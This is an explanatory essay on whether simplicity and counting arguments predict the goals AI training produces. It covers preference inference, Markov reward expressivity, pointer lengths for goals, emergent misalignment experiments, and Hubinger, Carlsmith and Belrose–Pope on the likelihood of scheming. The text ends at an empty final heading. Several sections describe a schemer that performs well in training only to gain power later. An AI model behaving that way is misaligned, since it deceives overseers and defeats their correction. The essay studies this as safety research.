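*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that we can't find a person's goal by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. The paper describes the behaviour as a policy, π, which gives the action the person takes in every possible situation, and explains the policy with two parts. A reward, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns any reward into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

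Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces that behaviour. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume we already know the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise.

Take someone who buys fruit at the shop but eats a biscuit whenever one is on the desk. Five pairs that produce exactly this behaviour are:

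| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but gives in to food within reach | Health | Wants to be healthy and has a weak will |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly this |
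| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want |
| Flips the sign of the reward, then acts like the planner in the top row | Minus health | Wants to be ill and is very bad at it |

Most people would choose the top row. The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and they are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. To see why, take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra instructions. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. If all these instructions take c bits, then

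K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c.

The policy may take billions of bits, while c might be a few hundred. Flipping the signs of a planner and its reward takes equally few bits, so the bottom row is within c bits of the top one. This holds only if the language can express such operations briefly and wasn't designed to favour the top row.

A machine that wrongly adopts the reward in the bottom row will work to make the person ill. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Everitt and colleagues, who showed that if we can't rule out any reward, every policy a machine could follow falls short under some reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

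Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores its reward does no worse, because it takes no longer to run than π itself. If we require the planner and the reward to have similar lengths, we can divide the situations into two groups, putting the complexity in the planner for one group and in the reward for the other.

### Whether the intended pair is longer

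So far, the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum. The pair in the top row might still be the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is well above the minimum, and they give three reasons.

One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to specify the size of each such effect. Another is that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person, so choosing one account of someone's biases takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The third is that people have looked for a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

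Critics reply that these reasons show that the intended pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour, as the argument requires. A brain that really does contain a planner and a reward might have no shorter description than one in terms of those two parts. Critics add that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

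Armstrong responds to the comparison with physics by saying that the two tasks have different aims. Physicists mostly want to predict events, and a degenerate pair predicts a person's behaviour perfectly well, but we assign preferences in order to satisfy them, as *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the conjecture more simply, as the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

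The theory of description length makes the disagreement more precise. Because a pair determines the policy,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

up to a constant, where π* is the shortest program for π. The dispute is about the last term, the number of bits needed to pick out the intended pair when we already have the shortest program for the behaviour. If that program has one part that scores outcomes and another that plans, an instruction such as "split it here" may be enough. If the program has many parts, and there are 2^100 equally good ways to sort them into planner and reward, a typical way takes about 100 bits more. Nobody knows enough about the brain to say which is closer to the truth, so the conjecture is open.

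Even in the critics' best case, choosing the shortest pair wouldn't be safe. If the intended pair were the shortest, it would be at most c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, and another equally reasonable language could reverse a difference that small.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which we can't get from observation alone. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about each other's motives. Looking inside the person may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his is better, and she calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same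 action, but we might tell them apart by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do that, we would need to know which parts of her brain represent what.

### A short task that no reward function captures

Some goals with very short statements cannot be expressed in a given format. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards, usually from a Markov reward function, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. The agent tries to maximise the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks no such function can express.

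In a simple version of their main example, an agent alternates between a left and a right room and presses a red or blue button in each. The task is to press a different colour in each room. Of the four policies, only red–blue and blue–red (left room first) are acceptable.

Since the reward depends only on the current room and button, the value of a policy is the total from its choice in the left room plus the total from its choice in the right room. Call these totals L and R. The two acceptable policies have a combined value of

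L(red) + R(blue) + L(blue) + R(red),

and the two unacceptable ones have a combined value of

L(red) + R(red) + L(blue) + R(blue).

These are the same four numbers, so the sums are equal. But if both acceptable policies ranked above both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. So no reward function can produce that ranking.

More bits wouldn't help, because the proof holds for any four numbers, even with infinitely many digits. The task itself takes four bits to state, one for each policy, recording whether that policy is acceptable. This is the XOR problem again, with a reward function in place of a threshold unit. For 13 of the 15 non-empty sets of policies, some reward function ranks every policy in the set above every policy outside it. The two exceptions are "different colours" and "the same colour".

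Changing the format solves the problem. If the agent's situation includes the last button it pressed, a reward of 1 for changing colour is enough. Another solution is to use several rewards side by side. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some such combination can characterise any set of policies that assign a definite action to each situation. For the two rooms, one reward can count red presses and another blue presses, and a policy is acceptable if both totals are above zero.

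Some counterexamples in the work of Abel and colleagues matter less. In one of these, the task is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, no Markov reward can make one more valuable than the other. But the two policies never behave differently, so it is hard to see what anyone would lose by being unable to express this preference. A more natural example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must keep to it. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward function makes those four policies better than all the rest.

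Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and more sets lacked one as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can learn little from random sets about the tasks people actually want, for the same reason that we can learn little about honesty from most concepts. But for any particular task in a finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists, whereas there is no such test for Kolmogorov complexity.

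Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a problem with the form of a reward that adding detail might not fix. Philosophers have proved that when people have several objectives that can't be reduced to one another, certain sets of individually plausible ethical requirements cannot all hold at once. If human values include such a set, no ranking of outcomes satisfies every requirement in it, however long the ranking's description. Designers would have to drop a requirement or give the machine something other than a single ranking.

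## Counting the bits a goal needs once the agent has the concepts

A full statement of human values might fill thousands of pages, but an agent that already understands those values only needs something that marks them as its goal. The quantity to estimate is therefore the goal's conditional complexity given the agent's world model, which is the part of the agent that represents how things are and what would follow from its actions.

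Describing a world model w and a goal g takes about K(w) + K(g | w) bits. Hubinger adds a term for the procedure that turns a goal into plans, and assumes that all the candidate agents share the same procedure and world model. Those terms cancel when we compare two agents, so the comparison depends only on K(g | w), the complexity of each goal given the world model. Carlsmith estimates how large the difference could be, first when the world model isn't given and then when it is.

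### What a concept costs to store

GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, seems to represent honesty, helpfulness, reward and a great many other human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. Suppose that concepts as complex as honesty take up at most 1 per cent of them, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. (An unabridged Webster's dictionary, Carlsmith notes, has about 500,000 words.) Then

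10^12 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10^6,

so each concept gets at most about a million parameters. A rival goal that took only one parameter would save 999,999, or a millionth of the model.

Both inputs are guesses, and the result is an average. Honesty could take 100 times as many parameters as the typical concept on the list, which would still be only a ten-thousandth of the model. The division also assigns each parameter to one concept, but networks store many features in overlapping patterns, and "honesty" presumably uses whatever represents belief and speech.

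A million parameters is only a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, but it could store a long description. Small networks trained on random data stored 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million parameters could store 3.6 million bits, or 150 pages of Python at 24,000 bits a page.

To perform well in training, a schemer has to represent what its trainers reward, so it needs the concept of honesty as much as an honest model does. Therefore, nobody expects it to save the parameters that encode this concept.

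### Pointers

A pointer is a short code that picks out a concept already stored in the world model. If an agent's goal uses a pointer, the part of the agent that holds the goal contains something like "go for that", where "that" refers to the stored concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well take more parameters to represent, but once an agent has both concepts, it isn't obvious why "go for that" should be longer when "that" is wabi-sabi.

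Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a database sorted from smallest to largest, so that a larger concept can need a longer pointer. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and comes 15th, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and comes 125,355th. In binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. If the code also has to mark where each number ends, a simple one takes 7 bits for the first and 33 for the second, a gap of 26. Both gaps are tiny compared with the difference of 9,977 parameters in storage.

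This follows from the counting theorem. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits, so a concept with an L-bit description comes before position 2^(L+1) in the database, and its plain binary address has at most L + 1 digits. If the database holds N concepts, no address needs more than about log2 N digits, however long the descriptions are.

Other ways of assigning addresses remove even this gap. If every address is 17 bits long, pointing to pleasure takes as many bits as pointing to wabi-sabi. If the most used concepts get the shortest addresses, honesty could have a shorter address than some simple concept that the model rarely uses. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the database picture at all, and points out that it requires a reason why concepts that are easy to store should also be easy to point to.

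He thinks the simplicity argument for scheming is strongest if we ignore the bits needed to store the concepts and compare only the lengths of the pointers to them. Suppose the goal the trainers intended is at location 12,634, and seeking reward within each training episode is at 35,364. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, and if one such goal is at location 100, its address has 7 binary digits, compared with 14 for the intended goal and 16 for reward. But the same reasoning can also favour the intended goal, because if training makes the concepts it uses easier to point at, the intended goal and reward should benefit most.

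### Fifty bits in a trillion parameters

Carlsmith sets an upper limit on the difference by supposing that the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could become goals. There are 2^50 strings of 50 bits, one for each concept, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to an average concept takes at most 50 parameters. A rival goal with a zero-length pointer would therefore save at most 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

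The number of concepts hardly matters, since a thousand times as many would add only 10 bits. The other assumptions need more care:

- **The code is efficient.** Nothing forces a network to write its pointers in the fewest possible bits. If it marked its goal with a separate list of 10,000 numbers, the pointer would take 10,000 parameters, which is still only a hundred-millionth of the model.
- **The target is average.** An average over 10^15 concepts tells us almost nothing about one of them. A code could give honesty a pointer of a million bits and every other concept 50, and the average would rise by less than a billionth of a bit. Equally, honesty could have a far shorter pointer than most concepts.
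- **One parameter holds one bit.** At 3.6 bits per parameter, 50 bits would fit into 14 parameters, so this assumption is on the cautious side.

The calculation also treats the two agents as identical apart from their goals. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, which might take parameters that other models don't need. Fifty bits is about six characters of program text, so very little extra machinery would cancel the reduction in length. But a capable model may need most of that machinery anyway.

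The estimate mainly lacks a reason to measure 50 bits as a share of the model's capacity. Fifty bits is a twenty-billionth of that capacity, but under the length-weighted prior, a goal with a pointer 50 bits longer starts out 2^50 (about 10^15) times less probable.

How much the difference in length matters depends on how training responds to length. Carlsmith is most persuaded by the idea that a shorter goal frees parameters for other work. If that is the only advantage, the difference is negligible, because a trillion-parameter model would gain practically nothing from 50 more parameters. If training instead picks models with probability roughly proportional to 2^−length, the difference is decisive unless the data counteract it. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and whether it selects short goals is a separate question from how short they are.

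In an ordinary learning problem, data could easily overcome a 50-bit disadvantage. Suppose one goal predicts the correct action with certainty on some example, and its rival gives that action a chance of one half. Each such example doubles the first goal's odds relative to its rival, so 50 of them make up for 50 bits. If the agent didn't already have a world model, a gap of 3.6 million bits would take 3.6 million examples. But a schemer takes the actions that training rewards, for reasons of its own, so there may be no examples that count against it.

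As a model learns more about the world, it may take fewer bits to specify any goal in terms of the model's concepts, including an unintended one. The difference in bits between the intended goal and the unintended ones is what matters, and a better world model need not shrink it.

### Barnett and Yudkowsky on specifying values

The claim that human values are complex seems to have different implications once a machine can answer questions about those values. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

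Barnett separates three achievements that people often confuse: understanding human values, giving people a function they can use to evaluate any outcome, and caring about making outcomes good by that function. He agrees that MIRI never expected an advanced AI to lack understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. His argument is about the usable function. A machine that only understands values could lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gives generally reasonable answers to moral questions and mostly does what people mean. He expected people would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and get judgements about as good as an ordinary person's.

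Barnett also argues that MIRI once considered this part difficult. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the formal specification might match human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett replies that current language models seldom take instructions so literally.

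One commenter restated his point in terms of description length, and he accepted the summary. A line of code that asks GPT what is good is now a very short message that picks out roughly human values. Given the model, the conditional complexity of those judgements is tiny. Nobody could write Frankena's list of human values on one page of Python, but a page is more than enough if the code can call a language model.

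Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* by distinguishing what a machine can predict from what it wants, a distinction he later added to his essay on wishes. He thinks getting something into an AI's preferences is much harder than getting it into its predictions, and that the hidden complexity of wishes makes it harder still, because so much has to go into the preferences correctly.

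One reason to expect that a model could understand people without caring about them is that false beliefs lead to bad predictions. If a model has a mistaken idea of human psychology, training on its predictions about people will tend to correct that idea. But a model that doesn't care about people can predict them just as well as one that does.

Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program. It is, but others replied that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and can't keep up with the machine, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. The comparison still shows that a short pointer to what's good is not enough. Something also has to make the agent act on the answers, and the answers have to stay sound when the agent searches hard for high-scoring outcomes.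 A judge may misjudge the strange rescues that an Outcome Pump would find, even if it judges ordinary ones correctly.

In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik said that current language models do care about people's preferences. He saw the difficulty as getting powerful systems to care robustly, so that they have no competing aims, extend the preferences correctly to new cases and don't break down when they optimise much harder. Others doubted that anyone can separate predicting from preferring inside a model. Stephen McAleese pointed out that a reward model, which scores answers during training, often starts as a copy of the language model, so it should contain everything the language model knows.

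Part of the dispute is about what "human values" refers to. If it means the answers people give when asked, a language model already provides a short pointer. If it means what people would value after much more knowledge and reflection, the pointer also has to specify the process of reflection, and small errors in that specification could grow. Barnett quotes an entry from Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, that anticipated the idea of a short pointer. According to the entry, a rule that works out human values from evidence is plausibly much less complex than the values themselves, but as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule that survived criticism.

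A later commenter in the thread, defending Yudkowsky's position, questioned whether the right concept is in the database. The commenter argued that nobody sensible would put a model's picture of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. The concepts to install would instead be ones like corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction) and low impact, which rarely come up in ordinary life and so rarely appear in the training text. The reply was that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of doing what certain people say.

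Barnett seems right about specification. If a model's judgements are nearly as good as an ordinary person's, designers no longer need to write those judgements out by hand, and the complexity of value is mainly a reason to have machines learn values. This also weakens the step in Yudkowsky's argument from "much has to go in" to "it is hard to put in", because what has to go in may be a pointer of a few dozen bits. But even if a pointer to honesty is short, training won't necessarily produce it rather than a pointer to "whatever the raters approve of". If the two agree on every training example, more examples of the same kind won't help, just as more photographs of dogs on grass didn't help earlier.

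### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

Experiments can measure how much has to change to get new behaviour from a trained model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept all of a language model's weights fixed and added a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction was built from fixed random matrices, and only the multipliers on those matrices were trained. Every layer can share the same multipliers, so their number can be made as small as one likes.

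The main test was GSM8K, a set of school-style word problems, and the main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 multipliers raised the model's score from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same as the phrase "think it through carefully".

These gains came from reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the score reached only 83 per cent. They attribute the difference to the information each method supplies. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so 7,500 problems with four attempts each, repeated three times, supply at most 90,000 bits, and nearly all of these concern whether the answer is right. A worked solution also contains wording that has nothing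 to do with correctness, and a model that learns by imitation has to use capacity to learn it.

In a second experiment, on harder problems, the untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a baseline that Morris and colleagues take from another team, and training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8. The gain on GSM8K is therefore under 4 points, compared with 15 in the first experiment. The average over six mathematics tests is more informative. It rises from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, while training all 7.6 billion gives 55.2.

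Training so few parameters probably didn't teach the model to solve equations. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which fits that explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen, which also fits if Qwen's original training included similar problems.

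The result supports the idea that a short message can bring out something a model already contains. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because the model was already prompted to give the right answer, and training improved how well it did so. Nobody tested whether 13 numbers could make a model pursue a different goal, or whether one goal takes fewer numbers than another. Even for mathematics, the full description is longer than 208 bits, because it must include a program that generates the random matrices and combines them with the weights. Carlsmith's 50 bits likewise leave out whatever reads the pointer and acts on it.

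*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) comes closer to measuring a conditional complexity. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and estimates this length when the program can use a trained model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

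The measurements at different stages of training suggest that a model can have an ability stored in its weights without there being a short pointer to it. After pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, strong performance was possible but often took programs of megabytes or gigabytes (a megabyte is 8 million bits). After post-training, when developers train the model to be useful, less than a kilobyte could be enough. Post-training may make abilities the model already has easier to call up. However, these measurements were also of tasks rather than goals, and a model can follow instructions well for more than one reason.

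### Broad harm and narrow harm

Work on harmful behaviour bears more directly on goals, because it studies which of two dispositions a model acquires when both fit the data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the original result was published found it highly unexpected. They produced further examples with new datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

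A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine only, or to be harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and co-authors (2026) as arguing that the general disposition is easier to induce. Description length may explain why. In a database with 17-bit addresses, "be harmful" takes one address, while "be harmful about medicine and nothing else" takes at least two. If training favours short pointers, it would favour the broader disposition, even though the training examples were all about medicine.

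Li and colleagues' results conflict with that explanation, which predicts a model that is about equally harmful everywhere. They fine-tuned several models on the harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had another model score the answers to 822 varied prompts for "evilness". Answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, distance made no such difference.

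They also looked for a single internal direction that represents misalignment in general. In one model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it *more* harmful. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the harmful effect by about half on average.

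This is a problem for the idea that fine-tuning makes one stored concept of evil the agent's goal. Broad harm could still be easier to instil than narrow harm, since harmful behaviour can spread well beyond medicine and still weaken on less related topics. The scores are also fairly noisy, as the correlation between the automated judge and human raters was only about 0.6 on a sample of 200 answers.

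*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to undo the harmful training almost at once, mostly because the responses in the two datasets differed in length. When the lengths were matched without changing the meaning, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

All this work scores what models write in reply to prompts. A model could write harmful answers because it has a harmful goal, because it imitates the style of its training data, or because it plays a character, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. To measure the pointer to a goal, researchers would have to find the smallest update that makes a model pursue honesty in situations unlike its training and the smallest that makes it pursue a rival goal, then compare the two in bits. They would also need a way to test whether the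 model pursues each goal, and a schemer must not be able to pass the test by behaving well.

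## Moving from a count of goals to a probability

Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's goal from its answers or its parameters, so people have tried to estimate the probability of scheming by counting goals. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to perform well in training, as long as good performance will help it gain power later. Far fewer goals lead to good performance without that motive. If training tends to produce the more numerous kind of goal, it will probably produce a schemer.

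### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) imagines God, who stands for the trainers, looking for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal, who stands for the schemer, would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to the letter because he is afraid of hell. All three behave equally well.

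By Hubinger's count, there is essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, because different copies and readings of the Bible would work equally well. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything at all over the long term. Specifying a Pascal, no matter which, therefore takes fewer bits than specifying the Christ.

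He also compares the simplest member of each group, assuming as before that they share a world model and a planning procedure and differ only in their objectives. A Christ has to contain the trainers' whole objective and a Luther has to contain a pointer to it, so both get longer as that objective gets more complicated. A Pascal can have a short objective, such as "paperclips", however complicated the trainers' objective is.

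Pascals do worse on speed, because before each good deed a Pascal has to do extra computation to work out that good deeds serve his mathematics. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage will protect us, because developers have little reason to favour models that compute less. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly did worst on new text.

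His best guess is that training favours deception by default, but he doesn't know by how many bits. He thinks a fairly simple measure might be enough to compensate for 10 bits, but that developers may have to change training fundamentally to compensate for 10,000.

### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith's strict counting argument uses the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming has to value gold coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it values them over a long enough period. So more schemers than non-schemers perform well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

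He doesn't rely on it, because it doesn't account for how training selects. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. He also compares training to Bob's choice of restaurant. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he prefers. If we treat all the restaurants as equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 per cent. If we treat the two cuisines as equally likely, it is 50 per cent. The number of restaurants still makes Chinese food a little more likely, since the best of ten Chinese restaurants is probably better than the only Mexican one.

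Even an enormous majority of schemers might not settle which kind of model training produces. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time, can halve the remaining candidates. A hundred steps would then offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But halving the candidates helps only if it removes schemers faster than non-schemers. When both get full reward, that can happen only if they differ in some other way, such as the extra computation a schemer's reasoning takes.

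The hazy counting argument is the version that sways Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this argument is unprincipled, but it still depends partly on the number of goals. For example, he gives much less weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with ordinary methods.

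### An argument that networks can't learn addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that overfits fits its training examples but fails on new ones, where it can do almost anything, whereas a network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

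They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are

19,999^100,000,000

functions from problems to answers, a number with about 430 million digits. Writing one of them down takes about 179 megabytes. Training used 992 problems, which leaves 99,999,008 problems open and 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit the training data perfectly.

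Belrose and Pope wanted the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right, but their software rounded it to zero. We can bound it by hand. Write N for the number of open problems. There are at most 2^N ways to choose which of them a function gets right, and a random function gets any given N/2 of them right with probability 19,999^−(N/2). The share is therefore at most

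2^N × 19,999^−(N/2) = (4/19,999)^(N/2),

which is less than one in 10^184,000,000. A trained network should have no hope of learning to add, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so can't be the explanation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect scores on the training data and were no better than chance on new data. Many were close, in parameter space, to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, a network found by ordinary training scored 98.5 per cent on new data but was surrounded by networks that scored below 53 per cent, where chance was 50. With suitable settings, wider networks also usually generalise better, whereas the parody implies that they should generalise worse because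 they can express more functions.

Belrose and Pope make the same reply to the hazy version of the counting argument. They argue that there also seem to be many ways to overfit, and that for years many researchers thought this possibility deserved substantial weight. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### Programs and their spare bits

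Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. Many programs can compute the same function. A function that a short program can compute has the most of them, because the bits the short program doesn't use can take any value.

Suppose every program has exactly 1,000 bits, and we have some data points that lie on a straight line. Instructions for the line take 100 bits, so the other 900 can take any value. Memorising the points takes 50 bits of instructions and 10 bits for each point, or 600 bits for 55 points. The remaining 400 bits can specify the program's answers everywhere else.

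| Way of fitting 55 points | Bits it needs | Functions | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | 100 | 1 | 2^900 |
| A memorised table, with any answers elsewhere | 600 | at most 2^400 | 2^400 |

Functions that memorise may outnumber the line by 2^400 to one, but programs that compute the line outnumber programs that memorise by 2^500 to one. Programs that compute the line make up 2^−100 of all programs, which is the weight the length-weighted prior gives a 100-bit program.

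The amount of data also matters. With only three points, the table takes 80 bits, and programs that memorise the points outnumber programs for the line by about a million to one. Each additional point adds 10 bits to the table and none to the line.

The same calculation refutes a second parody by Belrose and Pope. They argue that a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to everything outside its training set, which is simpler than generalising. But the program for that network also has to contain the table, which for 55 points is far longer than the line.

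Critics pointed out that Hubinger's talk had counted only one Christ, meaning a model that wants exactly what God wants, although a great many programs would fit that description. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level explanation and that he had always had parameter settings in mind. Others objected that nobody knows enough about parameter settings to count them. Both sides seem to agree that counting functions is wrong, so the parody is a good objection to any argument based only on the number of possible behaviours.

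### Whether a schemer is like a table

The parody does not defeat the argument about programs as well, because a scheming program, unlike a table of memorised answers, doesn't grow with every example. A schemer works out the right answers with the same machinery as an honest model, and needs only some extra instructions for deciding that right answers will serve its goal.

Suppose every capable model needs 600 of the 1,000 bits for its world model and planning. An honest model also needs a pointer to the intended goal, which takes 50 bits if we use Carlsmith's figure. That leaves 350 bits free, so there are 2^350 honest programs. A schemer can use nearly any 50-bit pointer, so those bits are free as well. If its extra instructions take e bits, there are about 2^(400−e) schemers.

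If e = 20, schemers outnumber honest programs by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion to one, and if e = 80, the ratio is reversed. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, and nobody knows what e is for a real network.

Pope has argued that e is large enough to matter, by comparing a schemer with an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then deletes it and draws the picture the user asked for. The circuits for drawing and deleting the llama constrain parameters that could otherwise have any values. By this argument, such networks are rarer than networks that just draw the picture, even though there are countless llamas to draw and only one direct method that leaves the llama out.

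Hubinger answers that scheming, unlike drawing llamas, helps a model perform well. To perform well, a model has to work out what its trainers reward, and almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. An honest model may instead have to store a detailed specification of what the trainers want, which in the example would make the honest pointer longer than 50 bits. The disagreement is then about whether the specification is longer than the schemer's extra reasoning. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning substantially outweigh the benefit of a shorter goal, though he counts the reasoning's effect on performance as well as its length.

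### What counting adds to simplicity

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes says that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are the same. For example, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", but a machine given only the shorter string will read whatever is next in its memory, so its goal will be random. The probability is the same whether we describe this as one short program or as many longer ones. He adds that neither description implies that networks can't generalise.

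Zack Davis, another commenter, asks what the counting contributes if simplicity supplies the weights. Most lottery tickets lose, and because the organisers made every ticket equally likely to win, we can infer that ours will probably lose. Suppose instead that a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every number between 0 and 1 is the wrong value for its chance of heads, but we can still be about 95 per cent confident that the right value is between 0.57 and 0.63. Counting the wrong values isn't enough to tell us how confident to be, because some values are far more probable than others.

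One reply was that we can count the items and multiply by their probabilities. Davis objected that this turns every correct calculation into a counting argument.

Counting goals does matter in the 1,000-bit example. A schemer with one particular goal has to fix the same 50 bits as the honest model and e more, so it has only 2^(350−e) programs. Each individual schemer is therefore less probable than the honest model. If schemers are more probable as a group, it is because there are about 2^50 of them to add up. So the number of goals affects the total once we have a weight for each goal, but we can't get the weights from that number.

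### The coin at the end of the level

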